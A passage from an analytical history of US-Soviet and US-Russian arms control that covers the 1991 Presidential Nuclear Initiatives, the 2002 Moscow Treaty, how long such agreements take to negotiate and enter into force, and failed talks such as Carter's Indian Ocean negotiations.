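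Bush also offered to give up all US land-based missiles with more than one warhead, and to cut US submarine warheads by about a third, if the former Soviet states gave up their own multiple-warhead land-based missiles. Yeltsin suggested going lower, to between 2,000 and 2,500 strategic warheads for each side. The cuts that each president could order by himself went ahead, but these further cuts needed a treaty that both sides and their legislatures accepted. The two presidents signed START II in January 1993, more than fifteen months after Bush had first proposed a ban on multiple-warhead land-based missiles, but the treaty never entered into force.

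### Counting the warheads

The American record is fairly good. On 2 July 1992, just under nine months after Gorbachev's reply, Bush (1992) announced in *Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative* that all the planned withdrawals were complete. Destroying the weapons took longer. The United States had dismantled nearly 3,000 tactical warheads by the end of the 1990s, and it took apart the last nuclear artillery shell in 2003.

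Koch adds that the American stockpile shrank by half between 1990 and 1994. According to official figures, it fell from roughly 21,400 warheads to 11,000. The initiatives did not cause all of this decline, because START I and the end of the Cold War had already made many weapons redundant. The figures exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantling, so they measure how fast the United States retired weapons, not how fast it destroyed them.

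Russia has never published comparable figures. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 range from about 15,000 warheads to almost 22,000. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms control specialist and member of parliament, produced the most detailed estimate in the late 1990s:

| Soviet tactical warheads | Stock in 1991 | To destroy under the pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range missiles | 4,000 | 4,000 |
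| Artillery | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Land mines | 700 | 700 |
| Air defence | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Naval | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Tactical aircraft | 7,000 | 3,500 |
| Total | 21,700 | 13,700 |

These round numbers are approximate. The naval figure is also too high, because the pledge was to destroy one third of the naval warheads, or about 1,700. If the true stock was nearer 15,000, the pledges required eliminating several thousand fewer warheads than Arbatov's total.

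The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons and calls this the deepest reduction in nuclear arsenals to date. Arbatov's 13,700 and the 3,000 American warheads add up to almost the same number, but those totals cover warheads due to be destroyed, and both navies also stored weapons they did not promise to destroy. The 17,000 figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate of the change.

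Russia quickly withdrew the weapons to its own territory. The last tactical warheads in Ukraine left in May 1992, seven months after Gorbachev's announcement. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, had stopped the shipments for about a month that spring because he had no assurance that Russia would destroy the warheads. He resumed them after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians observe the dismantling, but the United States never obtained similar access.

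Destruction was slower, partly because Russia was short of money. In April 2000 the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that his country had destroyed a third of its naval warheads and half of its air defence warheads and aircraft bombs, and was about to finish destroying its mines and its warheads for missiles and artillery. The Arms Control Association compared statements that two Russian ministries made on the same day in October 2004. The Defence Ministry said that Russia had met its obligations by "dismantling nuclear warheads from ground-based tactical missiles" and removing weapons from ships and submarines. The Foreign Ministry said only that Russia had "practically carried out in full" the reductions. The Defence Ministry's statement is more confident, but it could mean that soldiers had only removed the warheads from the missiles,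 not destroyed them.

### Has Russia kept its word?

The State Department judges these pledges by "adherence", the term it uses for political commitments. It reserves "compliance" and "violation" for agreements that are binding under international law. The distinction matters in practice because the other side may have legal remedies for a violation but has none for a broken pledge.

In 2005 the department complained that Russia had "failed to state publicly the status of the elimination" of its artillery warheads, air defence warheads, mines and weapons for its land-based naval aircraft, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. It did not accuse Russia of keeping the weapons. Gorbachev and Yeltsin had never promised regular reports, so Russia could withhold this information without breaking a pledge.

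The subject then moved in and out of the U.S. State Department's annual report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*. The 2017 report did not repeat the concerns. The 2020 report included a chapter of about six pages on the initiatives, longer than its entry on New START, the strategic arms treaty then in force. By 2023 the chapter was down to one paragraph, which referred readers to a separate report on tactical weapons. The 2024 and 2025 reports had no chapter on the initiatives. This does not mean that Washington is satisfied, because the department keeps some of its findings in secret annexes and has continued to report on tactical weapons separately.

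The latest of those separate reports dates from March 2026. The State Department found "no indications of a large-scale increase in the overall numbers of warheads" for non-strategic weapons, in a passage quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026). That is mildly reassuring about the arsenal's size, but it does not establish that Russia destroyed the types it promised to destroy.

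In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's non-strategic warheads at up to 2,000, and the Federation of American Scientists estimated 1,477. On Arbatov's figures, Russia could have kept 8,000 and still honoured the pledges. Its total is therefore far below what they allowed, probably because old warheads wore out and Russia did not replace them all. The doubts about compliance concern the categories of warhead that Russia promised to eliminate entirely. Russia fields the Iskander, a ground-launched short-range missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, and according to the Congressional Research Service it has been preparing missile and aircraft units in Belarus for nuclear weapons. Nuclear warheads for the Iskander would contradict Gorbachev's promise to eliminate all warheads for tactical missiles, at least on a plain reading. A Russian official could reply that the promise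 covered only the warheads that existed in 1991, and there is no agreed text to settle the argument. Russia also no longer regards the pledges as politically binding.

### The method as a model

Koch, quoted in *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (Young, 2016), considered the first announcement unprecedented because it made deeper cuts, in more kinds of weapons, than any earlier measure. The comparison with treaties supports this. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the most drastic arms treaty up to then, eliminated just under 2,700 missiles in three years, after negotiations that began in 1981. START I was signed in July 1991 but entered into force only in December 1994, because diplomats had to settle which successor states would be parties after the Soviet Union broke up. By then, all American ground-launched and naval tactical weapons had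 been back on American territory for more than two years.

The treaties, however, provided verification, which the initiatives lacked. Under the 1987 treaty, inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles, so the exact number is public. The estimate of 17,000 tactical weapons withdrawn under the initiatives could be wrong by thousands. The initiatives were faster partly because neither side had to prove what it had done, but Washington is still uncertain about the Russian arsenal as a result.

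Gorbachev's reply proposed talks on a binding treaty with verification, which the Bush administration could have pursued alongside the unilateral pledges but did not. Since at least the mid-1990s, the United States has wanted negotiations on tactical nuclear weapons and Russia has resisted them. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, called Russia's advantage in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" to the United States, according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The United States has few of these weapons left to trade because it has already given up most of its own.

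The officials of 1991 had good reason to move quickly. They feared that Soviet warheads might end up in the hands of several new governments, or outside any government's control. The Soviet Union dissolved less than twelve weeks after Gorbachev's reply, so a treaty begun that autumn would have lost one of its parties by the end of the year. But the two sides could still have held slower talks about counting and inspection after the quick withdrawals, and Yeltsin's government might have agreed to more in 1992 and 1993 than its successors did.

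It is unclear whether the method would have worked without the Soviet collapse. The coup had discredited the Soviet military leaders who might have resisted, and Gorbachev badly needed Western support. His generals also had their own reasons to move tactical warheads out of restless republics and into Russia, and Bush's announcement gave them a public occasion to do so. The Soviet response is therefore a poor guide to how a confident rival would react to a similar announcement.

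Later cases support the same conclusion. In 2010 the United States announced that it would retire the nuclear cruise missile it had taken off its submarines in 1991, and Russia announced nothing in return. Russia did respond to President George W. Bush's unilateral cut in strategic warheads in 2001, but it also wanted a treaty.

In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, Sokov and Potter recommended using the method again in 2018, when formal negotiations looked unpromising, because a president can use it without legislative approval. Bush could act in three weeks because he commanded the weapons, the armed services did not much want them, and the cuts made sense even if Moscow did nothing. Those conditions could recur between two stable governments, so the argument does not depend on the Soviet collapse. The collapse probably explains the scale of the Soviet response, and perhaps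 why there was one at all.

The method's third feature, the freedom to stop, is starting to matter on the American side too. Congress has required the Navy to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, which would reverse one of Bush's main pledges. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was planning to give tactical nuclear weapons a larger role in its guidance for nuclear war. Neither step requires the United States to withdraw from a treaty or notify Moscow.

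## A short treaty with few duties: the 2002 Moscow Treaty

In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced a large cut in American strategic nuclear warheads. He wanted to make it without a formal agreement, much as his father had done with tactical weapons ten years earlier, but President Vladimir Putin of Russia wanted a signed document. Six months later the two governments agreed on the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or Moscow Treaty. The United States accepted a legally binding treaty but got nearly all the content it wanted. The text left out most of what earlier negotiators had spent years settling.

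### From a handshake to a treaty

Bush had called for further nuclear cuts in a speech on 1 May 2001, but the Pentagon was still reviewing American forces and he had no number to offer. In July he and Putin met in Genoa and agreed to begin consultations on offensive and defensive weapons together. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia argued for a formal treaty limiting each side to 1,500 warheads, while the Bush administration wanted each country to choose its own level.

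On 13 November, with the review finished and Putin visiting the White House, Bush said the United States would reduce its "operationally deployed" strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the next decade. At the time, it had between 5,000 and 6,000. Bush saw no need for "endless hours of arms control discussions" and thought a handshake would be enough, though he offered to write the figure on a piece of paper. Putin said Russia would "try to respond in kind", but asked for a reliable and verifiable agreement.

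A month later the United States gave notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had restricted missile defences since 1972. Putin called the decision a mistake and, in the same statement, proposed a legal agreement to cut strategic arsenals to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads a side.

The two presidents had therefore announced overlapping ranges before talks on a text began in January 2002. Colin Powell, by then secretary of state, insisted to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the American figure had never been up for negotiation. He summarised Bush's message to Putin as "We are going there unilaterally. Come with us or not" (*Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction*, hearings, 2002).

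The Bush administration was divided over whether the agreement should be binding. Pentagon officials opposed any binding limit because they wanted to be free to raise or lower the number of weapons as the world changed. Powell favoured a binding document, which he thought would help Putin answer Russian critics of his friendly policy toward the United States. Bush sided with Powell in March, saying there should be a document that "outlives both of us".

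Bush had not yet decided between an executive agreement and a treaty. Joseph Biden, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Jesse Helms, its senior Republican, wrote to the White House in mid-March to insist on a treaty. Bush gave way on 13 May, when he announced that the United States and Russia had agreed on a treaty. Biden recalled that the president told him at a ceremony, "Well, you got your treaty. Now you owe me."

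### Four disputes and how they ended

The hardest question was which warheads to count. START I, the strategic arms treaty of 1991, assigned a set number of warheads to each type of missile and bomber, regardless of how many each one actually carried. Russia wanted similar rules, and by some reports stricter ones that would have counted the maximum number of warheads each missile could carry. The United States wanted to count only the warheads on missiles in their launchers and the weapons kept at heavy bomber bases.

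A Trident submarine with 24 missiles, each able to carry eight warheads but loaded with only four, would count as 192 warheads under the stricter Russian rule and 96 under the American one. While it was in a shipyard for an overhaul, with no missiles on board, the American count would fall to zero. The force the Pentagon planned to keep would have counted as nearly 4,000 warheads under START I's rules, so Bush could not have accepted those rules without changing his plans. Russia dropped its demand in early May, apparently because its negotiators saw that they would otherwise get no limit on American weapons. Bush announced the agreement soon afterwards.

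The two sides also disagreed about what to do with the warheads they removed. Russia wanted "irreversible" cuts, which meant destroying those warheads. The Americans replied that no earlier treaty had required this. In March Sergei Ivanov, the Russian defence minister, accepted that both sides could store warheads for some time. Bleek (2002), in *U.S., Russia Sign Treaty Cutting Deployed Nuclear Forces*, reported that Moscow had publicly called for verified destruction. But Powell told the Senate that the Russians had never proposed a system for it in the talks. Both accounts could be true if Russia made the demand in public without drafting rules for verification.

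American officials suggested verifying the treaty by exchanging more information and visiting particular sites. Russia wanted a formal system with set numbers of inspections. The two sides could not agree and promised to keep talking after the signing. Powell later testified that the administration "did not seek any new verification measures", which presents what looks like a failed negotiation as a choice. In March Bush had called verification "the most important thing".

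The fourth dispute was over missile defence. Russia wanted an assurance that American defences would not threaten its deterrent, but the United States refused to put one in the treaty. The presidents dealt with the subject in a separate political declaration, signed the same day, in which they promised exchanges of information and visits to missile defence tests.

John Bolton, the under secretary of state who led much of the negotiating, explained the speed differently in On the Line's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Accord* (2002), a broadcast interview. He said that both presidents had already set their policies, and that American and Russian officials had spent much of the previous year discussing the ABM Treaty. Those discussions failed, but Bolton thought they had helped prepare for the Moscow Treaty. If he was right, some of the work on the treaty was done before the months usually counted as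 its negotiation.

Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, said the negotiation took about six months, which matches the time between Bush's announcement of 13 November and the agreement of 13 May. Six months is the best figure for the proposal clock because Bush proposed the idea that succeeded, a limit that each side would reach in its own way. The negotiation clock is about four months, counted from January. A forecaster who defined the measure more broadly, as a cut to roughly 2,000 warheads, would have to count from Boris Yeltsin's suggestion of January 1992 and would get more than ten years. That period would include START III, a treaty that Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed in 1997 to pursue but never concluded.

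### The five articles

The treaty's official text (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 2002) has fewer than 500 words, about half of them in a preamble on partnership and earlier commitments. The two sides could not agree on a single title. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Americans did not want the word "arms" in the English version because it might imply that they had to destroy weapons.

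Article I contains the treaty's only limit. Each country must reduce its strategic nuclear warheads so that by 31 December 2012 their number "does not exceed 1700-2200", which in practice meant 2,200. The article does not define a strategic nuclear warhead but refers to statements the two presidents made in November and December 2001. Only Bush's included the phrase "operationally deployed". Powell told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that each side could define the term for itself. He also argued that by signing, Russia had accepted the American method for American warheads. Two days before the signing, the Russian foreign ministry had rejected the American reading and said that the new commission would deal with the matter.

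The second sentence of Article I lets each country decide the make-up of its own forces. Russia therefore no longer had to prepare for START II's ban on multiple-warhead land-based missiles and could keep its old ten-warhead ones.

Article II notes that START I remains in force. Article III sets up a Bilateral Implementation Commission, to meet at least twice a year, but gives it no agenda or powers. General Yuri Baluyevsky, a senior Russian officer, hoped to use the commission to discuss what to do with stored warheads, but those discussions never took place. The commission rarely met, partly because the treaty had so few rules that its members had little to discuss.

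Under Article IV, the treaty was to expire on 31 December 2012 unless the parties extended or replaced it. The cuts were due the same day, so, as the Arms Control Association pointed out in 2003, that was the only day they had to be in effect. Before then, either country could stop reducing its forces or even increase them, subject to START I's higher limits. Some critics concluded that neither country could violate the treaty. An American official told Bleek that a country would break it by acting in a way that made compliance impossible, but that would be hard to prove years before the deadline.

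A party could also withdraw on three months' notice and, unlike under the 1963 test ban treaty, did not have to cite extraordinary events. The Senate committee pointed out in a written question that either side could announce its withdrawal on 30 September 2012 and so escape the treaty's one obligation. The administration answered that this was implausible because both countries had already decided to make the cuts.

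Much of the difference in length between this treaty and START I comes from the rules that the negotiators left out:

| | START I (1991) | Moscow Treaty (2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 700 pages | 3 pages |
| Warhead limit | 6,000 | 1,700 to 2,200 |
| Counting method | A set number for each type of missile and bomber | Each side's own definition |
| Missiles and bombers | No more than 1,600 | No limit |
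| Interim deadlines | Yes | No |
| Destruction of launchers | Required for most of those removed from service | Not required |
| Destruction of warheads | Not required | Not required |
| Verification | Inspections, notifications and exchanges of data | None of its own |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice, with a reason | Three months' notice, without a reason |

Rumsfeld told the senators why he thought a longer text would have taken much more time to negotiate. Russia was still producing nuclear warheads and the United States was not, so negotiators would have had to decide how many stored American warheads balanced a Russian production line. They might also have argued about how many tactical weapons equalled one intercontinental missile, or whether to allow for American superiority in conventional arms. Each additional rule would have had to suit two very different arsenals. The Moscow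 Treaty avoided the problem by letting each government apply its own rules.

### A year to ratify

Bush and Putin signed the treaty in Moscow on 24 May 2002, and the Senate received it on 20 June. Almost no senators opposed it. Republicans liked the freedom it left the Pentagon, and Democrats welcomed any arms control treaty from the Bush administration. Biden hoped for a vote before the session ended, and Richard Lugar, who would soon succeed him as chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, expected both countries to finish ratification that year.

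The committee held its last hearing in September but did not vote until 5 February 2003. It approved the treaty unanimously and added two conditions and six declarations, which appear in the Acronym Institute's *US Senate Foreign Relations Committee Approves Moscow Treaty*. One condition required the president to report every year on the strategic forces of both countries. The treaty required no such report, so senators had to obtain it through American law.

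The full Senate consented on 6 March by 95 votes to none, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003). The Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, then postponed its vote because the United States had gone to war in Iraq, but approved the treaty on 14 May. Bush and Putin brought the treaty into force on 1 June by exchanging the ratification documents in St Petersburg, RFE/RL (2003) reported. This was their first meeting since they had fallen out over Iraq, according to Boese's *Bush, Putin Mending Ties, Sign SORT*.

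The treaty therefore took more than twelve months after signing to enter into force, about three times as long as the talks. A crowded Senate calendar and a war unrelated to strategic warheads caused the delay. The treaty had too few opponents to slow it. A short text can make ratification easier to win, but it cannot make legislators vote sooner.

### Relying on START I's inspections

The Bush administration expected START I to supply the information that the new treaty did not. Under START I, each country told the other where its strategic weapons were, gave notice when it moved or destroyed them, and admitted inspectors to its bases. These rules helped only partly with the Moscow Treaty, because an inspector could confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than START I assigned to it, but might not be able to tell how many fewer it carried. Powell formally reported to Congress that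 the Moscow Treaty was "not constructed to be verifiable". Rumsfeld said that Russia's warheads were impossible to verify anyway, and that neither side had any reason to cheat.

The other difficulty was that START I would expire on 5 December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline. In 2005 the State Department said that START I provided "important data" for monitoring the newer treaty. A year later, as the two governments began to discuss what should follow START I, it wrote only of "additional data". Russia wanted a new treaty with detailed definitions and rules, while the Bush administration proposed only to continue some of the monitoring. By May 2009, with seven months left, the two countries had not agreed whether to extend START I or how to replace it (Woolf 2009, *Strategic Arms Control After START*).

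START I expired on schedule. For the next fourteen months the Moscow Treaty was still in force, but neither country had a treaty right to inspect the other's strategic weapons. President Barack Obama's administration had chosen to negotiate a full replacement, New START, with its own inspections. New START took effect on 5 February 2011 and ended the Moscow Treaty.

For most of its life, the Moscow Treaty could do without its own inspections because it relied on those in START I, which other negotiators had spent nine years on. Rumsfeld displayed the two texts side by side at the hearing to show how far relations had come, but the three-page treaty depended on the 700-page one. Two governments without an older treaty to rely on would have had to write verification rules or do without them.

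### Did it bind anyone?

The treaty's supporters argued that former enemies no longer needed long agreements. In a letter to the Senate, published in the White House's *The Moscow Treaty* (2002), Bush wrote that there was no need "to narrowly regulate every step we each take". Officials said the lack of rules showed that the United States trusted Russia in the way it trusted Britain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves U.S.-Russian Treaty to Cut Some Nuclear Weapons*. Lugar made the more practical argument that a treaty covering everything would have delayed the cuts, though he agreed with critics that stored Russian warheads and tactical weapons were a danger.

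Critics replied that the cuts were coming anyway and that the treaty did little to make them last. Biden, who supported ratification, noted that the treaty did not require either country to destroy any missiles or warheads. The United States planned to keep 2,400 warheads in reserve besides the 2,200 it would deploy. It could return some of the reserve warheads to service within weeks or months, and all of them within three years. Senators also worried that Russia would store thousands of warheads in poorly guarded sites, where terrorists might steal them.

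The administration's own witnesses gave the best evidence that the treaty added little. Powell said that "what we are doing in this treaty we were going to do anyway", and Rumsfeld said the United States would have made the cuts whatever Russia did. This weakens their argument about delay, since the Pentagon could have kept removing warheads while diplomats worked on a longer text. Rumsfeld answered that traditional talks encourage each side to keep unneeded weapons as bargaining chips. That had happened before, but Bush could have chosen not to do it.

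Russia also planned to reduce its arsenal. It was retiring old missiles faster than it could afford to replace them, and it had asked for a limit of 1,500 warheads. Lugar expected its forces to fall several hundred warheads below 2,200 with or without a treaty, but he thought Russia would need American money to dismantle its weapons on time.

The United States met its target more than three years before the deadline, with 2,126 operationally deployed strategic warheads by mid-2009. Under START I's counting rules, the American total in July 2009 was 5,916. The difference arose mostly because missiles carried fewer warheads than START I assigned to them, and because empty silos and converted submarines still counted. Most of the reduction from the 2001 level was real, in that far fewer warheads were ready for use, but the United States still had many of the launchers it would need to reverse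 it.

The Russian result is harder to check. State Department reports indicated that Russia, too, was on course to finish well before 2012. The Congressional Research Service gives two totals for Russian warheads under START I in 2009, 3,897 in its text and 4,864 in a table whose rows add up to only 4,138. Even a reliable START I total would not show whether Russia had met the Moscow Treaty's limit, because Russia could count warheads differently under that treaty and never had to explain how. The limit would have applied only on a single day at the end of 2012, when the treaty was no longer in force.

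The critics were therefore mostly right about the numbers, but the treaty did make the American plan more binding. In early 2002 the Pentagon had a definite programme only for reaching 3,800 deployed warheads by 2007. Officials said that further cuts would depend on the strategic situation then and on progress with missile defences and conventional weapons. The treaty made the second half of the reduction a legal obligation that Bush's successors would inherit. The withdrawal clause weakened that obligation, but abandoning it would have required a formal notice to Moscow instead of a quiet change of plan.

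The supporters' case depended more on good relations than on the text, and relations got worse. Russia objected to American plans for missile defence sites in Poland and the Czech Republic, and the cooperation the presidents had promised in 2002 did little to calm the dispute. Both countries still kept reducing their deployed warheads, probably because neither wanted to pay for weapons it no longer needed. In 2002 the Acronym Institute had reported that Moscow hoped the treaty would open a new round of arms control, while Washington hoped it would remove the subject from the relationship. What followed was closer to Moscow's hope, as within four years the two governments were again discussing definitions, counting rules and inspections.

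## How long narrow agreements take once failures are counted

Each of the five agreements, including the Moscow Treaty, was quick by some of the four measures of time and slow by others.

| Agreement | Proposal clock | Negotiation clock | Force clock | Operation clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum | 428 days | 76 days | 0 | 71 days |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1,564 days | 10 days | 77 days | 77 days |
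| Incidents at Sea Agreement | About 50 months | About 226 days | 0 | Almost 0 |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | 15 to 22 months | None (8 days between announcements) | None | 271 days |
| Moscow Treaty | 181 days | About 4 months | 384 days | About 7 years |

The Hotline agreement was signed on 20 June 1963, 428 days after the American draft of 18 April 1962 and 190 days after the working paper of 12 December 1962. The first test message came 71 days after the signing.

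The test ban's proposal period is measured from Eisenhower's offer on 13 April 1959 to 25 July 1963, when the negotiators initialled the text. The treaty was signed 11 days later, the Senate voted 50 days after that, and the treaty took effect after another 16 days, for a total of 77 days from initialling.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement took fifty months, counting from March 1968 to May 1972. The talks themselves lasted about seven and a half months, from about 12 October 1971 to 25 May 1972, and the delegations met on only 18 days.

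The operation clocks for the 1991 initiatives and the Moscow Treaty use American dates because Russia never published equivalent ones. The clock for the initiatives stops in July 1992, when the United States finished its tactical withdrawals. The clock for the treaty stops in mid-2009, when the United States was below the treaty's limit.

The median time from proposal to agreement for the five cases is between 15 and 22 months, depending on whether artillery or naval weapons represent the 1991 initiatives. For the four cases with negotiations, the median time from the start of talks to agreement is about 98 days. Counting only the talks would therefore give a forecast roughly one-seventh to one-fifth as long as counting from the proposal.

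Some of the figures depend heavily on the starting point. The test ban's time from proposal falls from 51 months to 11 if counted from the Western draft of August 1962, and the Hotline's falls from 14 to 6 if counted from the working paper. The Moscow Treaty's rises from 6 months to more than 120 if counted from Yeltsin's 1992 suggestion. Together, these changes raise the mean from about 28 months to about 42. The median stays the same because the 1991 initiatives are still the middle case, but this is partly luck, since one more case could move the median by a year or more.

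### Ten days or five years

People say that the test ban took ten days and that it took five years, and both are true. The three governments needed ten days once they had a nearly complete draft and had given up on the hardest subject. But the Geneva conference on ending nuclear tests had opened 1,728 days before the initialling, so getting a test ban of any kind took about four years and nine months.

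Forecasters have difficulty knowing which stage the talks have reached. On 14 July 1963, agreement was 11 days away. On 27 August 1962, when the Western delegations presented the draft that Gromyko later worked from, agreement was 332 days away, but the Soviet delegates rejected the draft and nobody could have known that it would succeed. The ten-day figure is useful only if there is good evidence that the last stage has begun. In July 1963 that evidence was Khrushchev's speech in East Berlin, two weeks before the talks.

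The long wait before a short negotiation sometimes passes without any talks. Sokov recommends keeping deadlocked talks going, because the test ban delegations were still meeting when the missile crisis made both governments want an agreement. The naval delegations, by contrast, didn't meet until 43 of the 50 months between proposal and signing had passed.

### Selection on the outcome

All five agreements in the table succeeded, and people remember them as examples because most came quickly. Social scientists call this selection on the outcome. The table would look the same if Washington and Moscow had attempted only these five narrow agreements, a success rate of 100 percent, or if they had attempted twenty and concluded only these five, a rate of 25 percent.

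Explaining why the five agreements were quick also requires looking at failed talks. None of the five required new inspections, but if several failed talks did not require them either, the absence of inspections cannot be the whole explanation.

Scholars of arms control have tried several ways to account for failures as well as successes. *U.S.-Soviet Security Cooperation*, a volume edited by Alexander George, Philip Farley and Alexander Dallin in 1988, collects 21 case studies, including unsuccessful attempts. SIPRI's *Success and Failure in Arms Control Negotiations* also uses case studies to examine why negotiations fail. Other studies compare whole rivalries. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the Soviet–American nuclear competition with a nineteenth-century naval race between Britain and France, in which the two governments never attempted arms diplomacy. Bonin's *Balance of Threat,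 Balance of Mind* (2016) compares pairs of nuclear rivals since 1949 and treats periods without arms control as one of the outcomes to explain.

### A longer list

A fairer list would include every US–Soviet or US–Russian attempt of the period to settle one practical security matter, provided that the governments at least opened formal talks or announced matching steps. Four minor successes belong on it:

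- The accident measures agreement of September 1971 committed each side to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons and to warn the other of certain incidents.
- An agreement of September 1987 set up a nuclear risk reduction centre in each capital. The American one opened on 1 April 1988, 199 days after the signature, and its links later served 13 agreements, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*.
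- The launch notification agreement of May 1988 required at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of strategic ballistic missiles.
- The agreement on dangerous military activities of June 1989 laid down rules for forces operating close to each other, including what to do when troops or aircraft strayed across a border.

None of the four agreements limited the size of either side's forces or needed a Senate vote. Three date from the last years of the Cold War, and the rapid improvement in relations at that time probably contributed to the success of all three.

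Seven other attempts are more informative, because most of them failed or took much longer than their signing dates suggest:

| Attempt | Period of talks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | Signed 1974, in force 1990 |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1974 to 1976 | Signed 1976, in force 1990 |
| Indian Ocean talks | 1977 to 1978 | No agreement |
| Arms transfer talks | 1977 to 1978 | No agreement |
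| Anti-satellite talks | 1978 to 1979 | No agreement |
| Temporary warning centre for the year 2000 | 1998 to 1999 | Worked as planned |
| Permanent joint warning centre | 1998 to 2000 | Signed 2000, never opened |

### A month to write and sixteen years to enter into force

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Kissinger and Gromyko agreed on the idea in March 1974, and Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty on 3 July. It went from proposal to signing in under four months, faster than any of the five main agreements.

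Ifft, one of the negotiators, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that Washington sent the American delegation to Moscow for "a few days" of technical discussions and that it stayed for five weeks. The delegations held nine formal meetings in the first ten days, whereas the SALT delegations of 1969 rarely held more than three a week. Scientists from either side could argue their case at a blackboard during meetings. Timerbaev, who represented the Soviet foreign ministry in the negotiations, says in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the work took about three weeks. "About a month" is a fair compromise between the two accounts, both written more than thirty years later.

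The delegations postponed the two hardest questions. They left the maximum yield for the summit to decide and printed the treaty on its formal paper with a blank space for the number. Timerbaev repeats an account by William Hyland, a former aide to Kissinger, in which the American military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger and Gromyko settled on 200, and Nixon then proposed 150 in the Kremlin. Brezhnev accepted after consulting two colleagues, and when Gromyko objected, Kosygin told him to sit down and listen.

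The other postponed question was peaceful nuclear explosions, which were as hard to tell from weapons tests as they had been in 1963. Soviet engineers were still using them to create underground gas stores and experiment with digging canals. Late one night in June, Ifft, an American colleague and Timerbaev decided, without instructions, to recommend a separate treaty on these explosions. The Americans took the idea to their ambassador, Walter Stoessel, that night, and both governments went on to approve it.

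The second treaty took much longer. Talks began on 7 October 1974 and produced a text in April 1976, after six sessions, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The two negotiations are unusually easy to compare because the same two men led the delegations, which met in the same Moscow building. The main difference was that the new treaty had to let foreign observers attend large explosions, and the negotiators had to specify what the observers could see and do. The second talks also lacked a summit a few weeks away. Either difference could explain some of the delay, but Timerbaev describes verification as a critical part of the negotiations.

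Neither treaty entered into force until 11 December 1990. The problem was again verification. Seismologists could estimate a Soviet explosion's yield only roughly, because the signal depended on the rock at the test site, and American newspapers began to publish leaked charges that the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit. The 1974 protocol provided for an exchange of data on test-site rock and past explosions that would have improved the estimates. But the exchange was to take place on ratification, which doubts about the estimates helped to prevent. British seismologists had calculated lower Soviet yields than the Americans had, and American experts took years to accept that the British method was more accurate.

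The two governments broke the deadlock after 1986 by writing new protocols that provided for inspections and measurements at the test sites. In August and September 1988, each measured an explosion at the other's site to try out the method. The threshold treaty took sixteen years and five months to go from signature to entry into force, more than fifty times as long as it had taken to go from proposal to signature.

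That figure overstates the practical delay. According to FAS, each government announced in 1976 that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit while it waited for ratification. Ifft still doesn't know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States did so by accident. A forecaster interested in behaviour should probably use the two years from signature to the announcements, while one interested in legal obligations should use the full sixteen years.

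### Three failures under Carter

President Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, started several talks with Moscow on narrower subjects than SALT. Three ended without an agreement.

On 9 March 1977 Carter said he favoured completely demilitarising the Indian Ocean, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Indian Ocean and Its Significance for U.S. Foreign Policy*. The Soviet president, Nikolai Podgorny, soon made a similar suggestion. By December US and Soviet delegations had met in Moscow and Washington and were meeting again, with Paul Warnke leading the American side, according to The Press' *Indian Ocean power ‘stable’* (1977).

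The aim by then was to keep naval forces at about their existing levels. Brzezinski (1978), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, outlined the open disputes to Carter that January. They were over how to describe earlier Soviet bomber deployments, whether to allow exceptions for evacuations and natural disasters, and whether to ban ships that serviced submarines. Warnke wanted to give way on the service ships because banning them did not fit with keeping forces as they were. None of these disputes looks harder than those the test ban negotiators settled in 1963.

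Events outside the talks did more damage. The Soviet Union was supporting Ethiopia in its war with Somalia, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to postpone the next round. Carter went ahead but had Warnke warn the Soviets sternly about their conduct. The February 1978 round in Bern was the last. In 1979, when the Soviet side asked about resuming, an American official suggested replying that the talks had made some progress before turmoil in the region interrupted them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Policy Review Committee Meeting*.

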